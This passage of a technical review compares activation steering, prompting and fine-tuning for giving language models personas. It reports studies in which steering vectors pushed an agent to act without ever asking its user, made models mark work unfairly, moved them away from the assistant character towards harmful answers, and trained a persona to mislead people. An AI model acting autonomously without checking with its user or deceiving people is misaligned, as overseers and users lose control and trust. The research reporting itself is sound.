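Steering was more reliable when the examples in a dataset agreed with one another, meaning that the differences in activations that CAA averages pointed roughly the same way. If one pair of answers gives a difference of (6, 0) and another gives (−2, 0), their average is (2, 0), which points the wrong way for the second pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer version of the research, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for many behaviours.

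Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the two groups of activations were clearly separated along the vector. They measured a preference between two tokens. Bas and Novak scored written answers instead and found almost no such link across their 50 behaviours, so the link may not hold for longer text. Checking whether the examples agree before using a vector is still sensible, since it takes no extra text generation.

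### Spillover between traits

Steering one trait often changes others. In *PERSONA*, the nervous vector also made the model more careless, which was unsurprising because the nervous and careless vectors overlapped. More surprisingly, Yap (2026) found in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* that vectors that barely overlapped had much the same effect as each other.

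Yap steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as an agent in 50 scenarios where the model could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Yap used five vectors, one each for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. The table gives each vector's effect on its own trait and on autonomy, in units of the typical spread between runs, where 1 is a large effect.

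| Vector | Effect on its own trait | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 |
| Risk-taking | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 |

All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user for help. The persistence and deference vectors reduced the traits they were supposed to increase. Yap concludes that the vectors mainly change one disposition, agency, which is the tendency to act independently instead of checking with the user. The model's actions still varied by vector. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its actions were running code, and with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches.

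Some of this result comes from how Yap measured behavior. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user anything, and as deferential if it did, so those two scores always move in opposite directions. A run in which the model did nothing also counted as autonomous. Yap reports that the persistence and risk-taking vectors mostly suppressed activity, so their scores of 1.29 may partly reflect inactivity. Yap counted tool use and risk separately, and both also rose with all five vectors, which supports the idea of a shared disposition. For two of the vectors, though, the rise in tool use was too small to distinguish from chance.

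The largest cosine similarity between any two of these vectors was 0.086. The comparison is rough because most of the vectors came from different layers, but it suggests that checking vectors for overlap won't rule out spillover. The vectors were also built from probes, which Sadeghi and Becker found can steer poorly, and Yap didn't test difference-of-means vectors.

As the strength of the autonomy vector increased, the number of actions the model took rose and then fell, as trait scores do in text. The average number of actions per scenario, not counting asking the user, rose from 0.30 to 2.10 at a strength of 2. At a strength of 5, the model took no actions in any scenario.

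Steering one trait can also change a model's safety behaviour. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* suggests that persona vectors are partly entangled with refusal. In its tests, the side effects mostly made models safer, except for a result for sycophancy in Llama. Each data point came from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Worse answers and harsher marks

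*Persona Matters* (Wu and Henriksson, 2026) tested how steering affects the quality of answers to school questions. Three models, steered with seven persona vectors in both directions, answered ten questions in science and English. A separate model marked the answers from 0 to 1 using the official marking guides.

Marks fell most consistently for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B. Its humour vector lowered the average mark by 0.42, and steering towards the opposite of each trait, including "serious" and "factual", also lowered its marks. A drop in both directions would be odd if the vectors only changed style. Wu and Henriksson found invented evidence, contradictions and stray planning notes in the failed answers, so the content had changed as well as the tone.

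In gpt-oss-20b, the evil vector lowered marks by 0.443, but no vector had a statistically significant effect in Qwen3-32B. The researchers used a strength of 2 throughout without scaling the vectors to each model's activations, so the steering may have been weaker relative to those activations in Qwen3-32B. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more resistant to steering.

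English answers were much more sensitive than science answers. In Qwen3-4B, marks changed by an average of 0.261 for English and 0.070 for science. A question about how substances cross a cell membrane has a few correct points to make, while a question about a story requires choosing evidence and building an argument. Playing a character is more like answering the story question, so tests on factual questions probably underestimate the damage.

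The researchers also had the steered models grade work. Models steered towards evil or impoliteness generally graded more harshly, and those steered towards goodness or optimism graded more generously. The average grade changed by no more than 0.03 in the Qwen models, but in gpt-oss-20b, steering away from evil raised it by 0.233 from a baseline of 0.525. Harsher grading could help make a strict schoolteacher character convincing, but for a school that only wanted a friendlier tone, any change in grading would be a fault, and one that is hard to see in any single grade.

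### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Moving a model away from its assistant character may also weaken its reluctance to cause harm. Lu and colleagues measured how strongly a model's position on the Assistant Axis correlates with harmful answers, without steering the models. They had each model play one of 275 roles and answer one of ten opening questions for that role, and recorded where its activations fell on the axis. They then asked one of 440 harmful questions, unrelated to the first, and checked whether the answer was harmful.

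The further a model's first answer was from the assistant, the more often its next answer was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on the model. Squaring those figures suggests that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Most of the variation therefore comes from other things, such as which character the model is playing. The demon is more harmful than the angel, for example, though both are about equally far from the assistant. Activations near the assistant's end very rarely preceded harmful answers.

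Distance from the assistant therefore seems to make harmful behaviour possible without making it likely for every character. Since the roles differ in their morals as well as their distance, the correlation can't show that distance itself causes harm. Steering provides some causal evidence. Lu and colleagues found that harmful answers became much rarer when they steered models towards the assistant, and slightly more common when they steered away.

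A gentler safeguard is their limit on how far the projection onto the axis can fall:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 2, the formula leaves a projection of 5 unchanged and raises a projection of −1 to 2. With suitable layers and values of τ, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in tests on Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

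Unlike a constant vector, this method leaves activations alone when they are already in the normal range, which may be why it does so little damage. But it would restrict the angel character as well as the demon. A writer who wants characters far from the assistant would need a narrower limit, perhaps one on cruelty alone.

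## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

To make a chat model play a sour lighthouse keeper, a writer can describe the keeper in a prompt, add a steering vector, or fine-tune the model on the keeper's lines. A prompt changes the text the model reads, steering changes its activations as it writes, and fine-tuning changes its weights. Prompting and fine-tuning also change the activations, because the model computes them from the text and its weights.

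A fair comparison uses the same model, the same character and similar tuning effort for every method. It also holds coherence equal, because a steered model can usually show more of a trait if its text is allowed to become less coherent. Few studies meet all of these conditions. Bas and Novak, for example, list fine-tuning as a third method in their study of 50 behaviours but report no results for it.

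### A prompt's effect on activations

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte measured what a prompt does to a model's activations, then trained a steering method to copy it. They gave the model a question along with an instruction to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and saved its answer. They then fed the saved answer back to the model twice, once after the question with the instruction and once after the question alone. The answer's tokens are identical both times, so any difference in their activations comes from the instruction:

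Δᵢ = aᵢ(with instruction) − aᵢ(without instruction)

Here aᵢ is the activation at the answer's i-th token.

A standard steering vector could reproduce this effect only if the difference Δᵢ had the same direction and size at every token. A single direction is plausible for a simple trait, but the sizes varied a lot. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others.

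Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the size of the push depend on the token:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · z, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The direction is z and the overall strength is α. The learned values w and b determine λ, which is how hard to push a given activation. For example, let w be (1, 0), b be −1, z be (0, 2) and α be 1. A token with activation (3, 1) has a λ of 2 and moves to (3, 5). A token with activation (0.5, 2) has a λ of 0 and doesn't move.

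Training adjusts z, w and b so that the steered activations match the prompted ones as closely as possible at the steered layer and all later layers. The training answers passed the usual filter for trait and coherence, so the method trains only on cases where the prompt worked. A larger version learns a separate z, w and b for every layer. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, this version matched the prompted activations from the tenth layer onwards more closely than a reworded prompt for the same trait did.

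### Trait scores at equal coherence

To compare methods fairly, Heyman and Vandeputte searched for steering strengths that gave coherence just above and just below the prompt's, then estimated the trait score at the prompt's coherence. The table gives the average score at that level for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
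| Learned constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Learned token-specific push, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Learned constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned token-specific push, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Standard steering reached between a third and a half of the prompt's score. The token-specific method at all layers did slightly better than the prompt in the Llama models and clearly better in Qwen. Varying the steering by token helped a lot when applied to one layer but made little difference when applied to all layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers may shift the effect of constant steering to the appropriate tokens.

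Like an ordinary persona vector, though, the learned method needs a prompt that already brings the character out. It can make the character appear more reliably, perhaps by leaving out the prompt's failures.

The same experiment helps explain why some studies rank steering above prompting. At a coherence of 80, standard steering in Qwen scored 74.8, slightly above the prompt's 71.6. But the prompt's answers were more coherent than that, and at their level of coherence steering scored only 34.8, about half the prompt's score. A study that required a coherence of only 80 would therefore rank steering slightly higher. In the two Llama models, standard steering scored well below the prompt even at 80, so a looser coherence requirement doesn't always change the ranking.

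Steering did slightly better on personality traits in Bas and Novak, but that result deserves the same caution because the steered answers were far less coherent than the prompted ones.

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards personality traits such as autonomy using a difference of means, and compared this with a prompt. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 for the trait, for following the user's request and for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of all three, an average that falls sharply if any one score is low.

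| Model | Trait alone: steering | Trait alone: prompt | Combined: steering | Combined: prompt | Combined: prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.16 | 2.57 | 3.10 | 2.99 | 3.10 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.77 | 2.41 | 2.78 | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.51 | 2.07 | 2.58 | 2.46 | 3.25 |

Steering clearly leads when only the trait is scored, but most of that lead disappears when the score also includes answer quality. When the prompt includes three example pairs, prompting ties with steering on Gemma and beats it on the other two models. Including those examples seems fair, since there were 70 training examples for each trait.

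Steering and prompting differ most on exact wording. When the target was to express autonomy by using the word "self-authored", steered models had combined scores below 0.1, while prompted models scored above 3. A prompt can contain the exact word, so prompting is the better way to give a character a catchphrase.

### AxBench and the effect of tuning

The best-known comparison of all three methods is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. It has 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that a model must work into its answers to unrelated requests. A judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for relevance to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is again a harmonic mean:

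3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0, so incoherent text about the concept gets no credit. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the requests and scored the best one on the other half. The table averages the results for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

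| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| Learned steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. LoReFT trains a small change to the activations, so it is close to steering, though Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning.

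Prompting also benefited most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller Gemma to 1.07 in the larger one, while standard steering with the difference of means stayed at about 0.24. If that trend continues, standard steering would fall even further behind in much larger models.

Later results changed the ranking of methods considerably. On the part of AxBench that Heyman and Vandeputte used, their all-layer method scored 0.871 in the smaller model and 1.120 in the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. In the smaller model, however, its answers were less relevant. They also list a LoRA variant trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which scored 0.793 in the smaller model, compared with 0.641 for the original LoRA.

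*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an even higher LoRA score, 0.914 in the smaller model, after choosing the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) according to the steering score. That would put fine-tuning ahead of the original prompt result. Steering with sparse autoencoder features had done very badly on AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought it close to the original LoRA score by selecting and labelling the features better. These studies may differ from the original in other ways too, but they suggest that the original ranking partly reflected how well the researchers had tuned each method.

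Requiring a minimum quality score can also change the results. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) set a minimum on AxBench for both fluency and following the request. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 cut the gap between steering methods' improvements over the unsteered model from 186 to 46 percentage points. At 1.7, no concept passed for every method, so the methods could not be compared.

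AxBench provides only indirect evidence about eliciting characters. Many of its concepts are topics or patterns in text, and getting a model to mention a topic, such as a bridge, is much easier than getting it to sound like a particular character.

### Fine-tuning a personality

*PERSONA* compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on personality, using a Llama-3-8B model and PersonalityBench, which has about 90 questions about everyday situations for each Big Five trait. The fine-tuned version uses LoRA. One prompt uses a single adjective, and another uses a longer description written by a model. Each score in the table is the sum of the results for the two ends of a trait.

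| Trait | Steering | Fine-tuning | Long prompt | One-adjective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 9.69 | 9.87 | 9.68 | 9.72 |
| Conscientiousness | 9.26 | 9.23 | 9.24 | 9.24 |
| Extraversion | 9.45 | 9.86 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Neuroticism | 9.79 | 9.42 | 9.54 | 7.18 |
| Openness | 9.81 | 9.66 | 9.21 | 6.31 |
| Average | 9.60 | 9.61 | 9.43 | 8.39 |

Steering matches fine-tuning on average without any training. But all four methods do well on the first three traits, and prompting with a single adjective scores slightly higher than steering on two of them. The scores seem to be near the top of the scale, so the test can't distinguish good methods from very good ones. The comparison also has no coherence score, and the steered answers varied more than the fine-tuned ones.

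A harder test is whether a persona survives pressure to drop it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, compared the three methods on 11 personas, including sarcastic, remorseful and poetic ones, in three small models. To fine-tune a model to adopt a persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements describing it and had a larger model answer questions in that character. They used DPO to train the smaller model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote reflections on its character and held conversations with itself, which they used as further training data.

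Each model was then told to forget about role-play and respond as its real self, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the answer. Prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering was much more robust in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen, and fine-tuning did best on average. These results are roughly as expected, because a new instruction competes directly with an earlier one in the prompt but doesn't change a steering vector or fine-tuned weights.

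Maiya and colleagues didn't match the methods for coherence in this test, and stronger steering should make a persona harder to dislodge. A judge found the fine-tuned answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. One steered sarcastic answer about vaccines degenerated into capital letters and a very long chain of hyphenated insults. The fine-tuned answers were also judged more coherent than the prompted ones in 57% to 93% of comparisons, so the prompts weren't a particularly strong baseline.

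Fine-tuning had little effect on standard benchmarks, except for a malicious persona instructed in its description to mislead people. In Llama, that persona's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 53.9.

These personas are mostly the assistant with a new temperament. The fine-tuned sarcastic Llama, for example, still describes itself as "just a language model". The study is good evidence that fine-tuning can give a model a lasting manner, but it doesn't test whether the same method would produce a character who believes he is a lighthouse keeper.

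### How far a fine-tuned persona spreads

A character should also stay the same when the conversation changes subject. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this for two personas, an unsafe adviser and a sycophant. They fine-tuned models on a persona's answers about one subject, such as medicine, and counted how often the persona appeared in answers about that subject and others.

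The two rates followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + k · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of answers that show the persona in the training subject, and q is the share in another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose a is −0.5 and k is 0.6. If half of the medical answers are unsafe, the rule predicts −0.5 for home repairs, or 31% unsafe answers. If 84% of the medical answers are unsafe, it predicts 0.1, or 54%.

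For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, a single line relating the two domains fit five models closely (R² of 0.97). Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along this line, so reducing the spread also weakened the persona in medicine. Training only the last three layers flattened the line, giving a slope of 0.37 compared with 0.63 for the first three. But sycophancy spread almost completely regardless of which layers were trained.

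Mukherjee and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5-14B. They used a fine-tuned model to build a vector from safe and unsafe medical answers, then added the vector to the original model. It produced unsafe advice on other subjects too, most often when added at a middle layer, but the slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth. Choosing a later layer can partly confine a fine-tuned persona to its subject, but there is no sign yet that this works for steering.

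For most fictional characters, a trait should spread across topics. A keeper who is sour about the weather should also be sour about the food. Spreading becomes a problem when a writer wants a villain who gives bad advice inside the story but not to the reader.

### Steering during training

Steering lasts only while the vector is in use. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a vector during reinforcement learning so that the model keeps the behaviour afterwards. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time. For example, a model that almost never explains things like an expert produces hardly any expert answers to reward.

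To build the vector, a teacher model rewrites the trained model's own answers in two opposite ways, for example as an expert and as someone teaching a child. The vector is the difference of means over 200 such pairs. In training, the model answers each question several times at different strengths. The reward for an answer is

reward = correctness + c × strength

where c sets how much the behaviour matters. The table shows an invented group of five answers with c set to 1.

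| Strength | Correctness | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| −0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |

The average reward is 0.6. Training changes the weights so that the unsteered model is more likely to write the answers that scored above average and less likely to write those that scored below. Here it most favours the correct answer written with mild steering and discourages the most expert-sounding answer because it is wrong. After many rounds, the model can write high-scoring answers without the vector.

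Training Qwen3-4B with a steering vector raised the judged expertise of its explanations on the MMLU-Pro exam from 26.3 to 64.3, and its accuracy from 44.0% to 75.4%. Expertise reached 45.0 with fine-tuning on a teacher's expert answers, and 30.5 when a written instruction replaced the vector during training. The advantage was smaller on mathematics problems, where the three methods scored 46.1, 43.1 and 39.8.

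The reward relies on stronger steering always producing more of the behaviour, which isn't a safe assumption for every trait. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector made a model talk more forgivingly but act less forgivingly, and this method would have rewarded that result. Zhang and colleagues tested expertise, confidence, brevity and resistance to misleading claims, all of which are simpler than a whole character.

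*First-Order Steering* (2026) turns a weight change learned by fine-tuning into a steering vector. These vectors can be added together like ordinary steering vectors. Fine-tuning and steering are therefore not sharply distinct, and a developer could train a character first and decide later whether to apply it as a weight change or a steering vector.

### Cost, control and persistence

The table compares what each method requires in practice.

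| | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a character | Write a description | Generate examples, then choose a layer and strength | Gather examples, then train |
| Extra work for each answer | Process a longer prompt | Add the vector at each token | Usually none |
| Removing the character | Delete the description | Set the strength to 0 | Restore the old weights or remove the LoRA |
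| Access needed | Ordinary use of the model | Activations during generation | Weights, or a developer's training service |

Prompting is usually the cheapest way to try a character. The AxBench prompts used in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) averaged 93 tokens, which cost little in one conversation but add up over millions. Prompting is also the only one of the three methods that works with most commercial chat models, since their developers rarely let users change activations. Fine-tuning makes sense for one character that many people will use, but *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) calls it impractical for applications that switch personas often.

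Steering and prompting can both provide graded control, though people often cite it as an advantage of steering. With steering, a writer can adjust a number instead of rewording a prompt. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* adds a similar numerical control to prompting through contrastive decoding, which compares the model's next-token predictions under different prompts and exaggerates the difference by a chosen amount. This requires access to the predictions, but not to the activations or weights.

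A model can also drift from a prompted character over the course of a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. One suggested cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the model pays less attention to the original instruction as the conversation gets longer.

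A steering vector should resist this kind of fading, because it acts on the thousandth token as directly as on the first. Fine-tuned weights also stay the same throughout. But most direct comparisons use single answers, so the advantage in long conversations is largely theoretical. The nearest test, by Maiya and colleagues, covers only fine-tuning. They had the original model answer first, then asked the fine-tuned model to "Tell me more", and used a classifier to score how reliably the second answer showed the persona. The fully trained models scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1, so they mostly recovered the character even after an ordinary assistant reply.

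### Using a prompt and a vector together

A prompt and a vector can make up for each other's weaknesses. A prompt can supply the keeper's name, his island and the year of the great storm, and a vector can make him consistently bad-tempered. This division fits Bas and Novak's idea that steering shifts dispositions but doesn't supply knowledge. *FleetPilot* (2026) similarly adapts a model to individual users by keeping relevant text in the prompt while steering the activations.

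The clearest measurements come from tests of formatting instructions, such as writing an answer in a set number of sections. Heyman and Vandeputte added their single-layer, token-specific steering to a prompt that already contained the instruction. In Phi-3-mini, the share of instructions followed rose from 72.5% to 89.8%, while coherence fell slightly, from 84.6 to 82.2. In Mistral-7B, the share rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell more, from 81.5 to 75.5.

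Adding steering to a prompt is less useful when the prompt already works well. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of formatting instructions from the prompt alone. Adding one all-layer version of steering raised this to 87.6% but lowered coherence from 94.8 to 80.0. Formatting is different from character, but a persona that is already convincing may leave equally little to gain, so it makes sense to start with the prompt and add only as much steering as needed to fix what remains.

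The vector also has to suit the character. A strong generic vector can obscure the individual traits that the prompt describes, as Jeong and colleagues' user vector did. A prompt can also override a vector that contradicts it, as Frising and Balcells found for extraversion.
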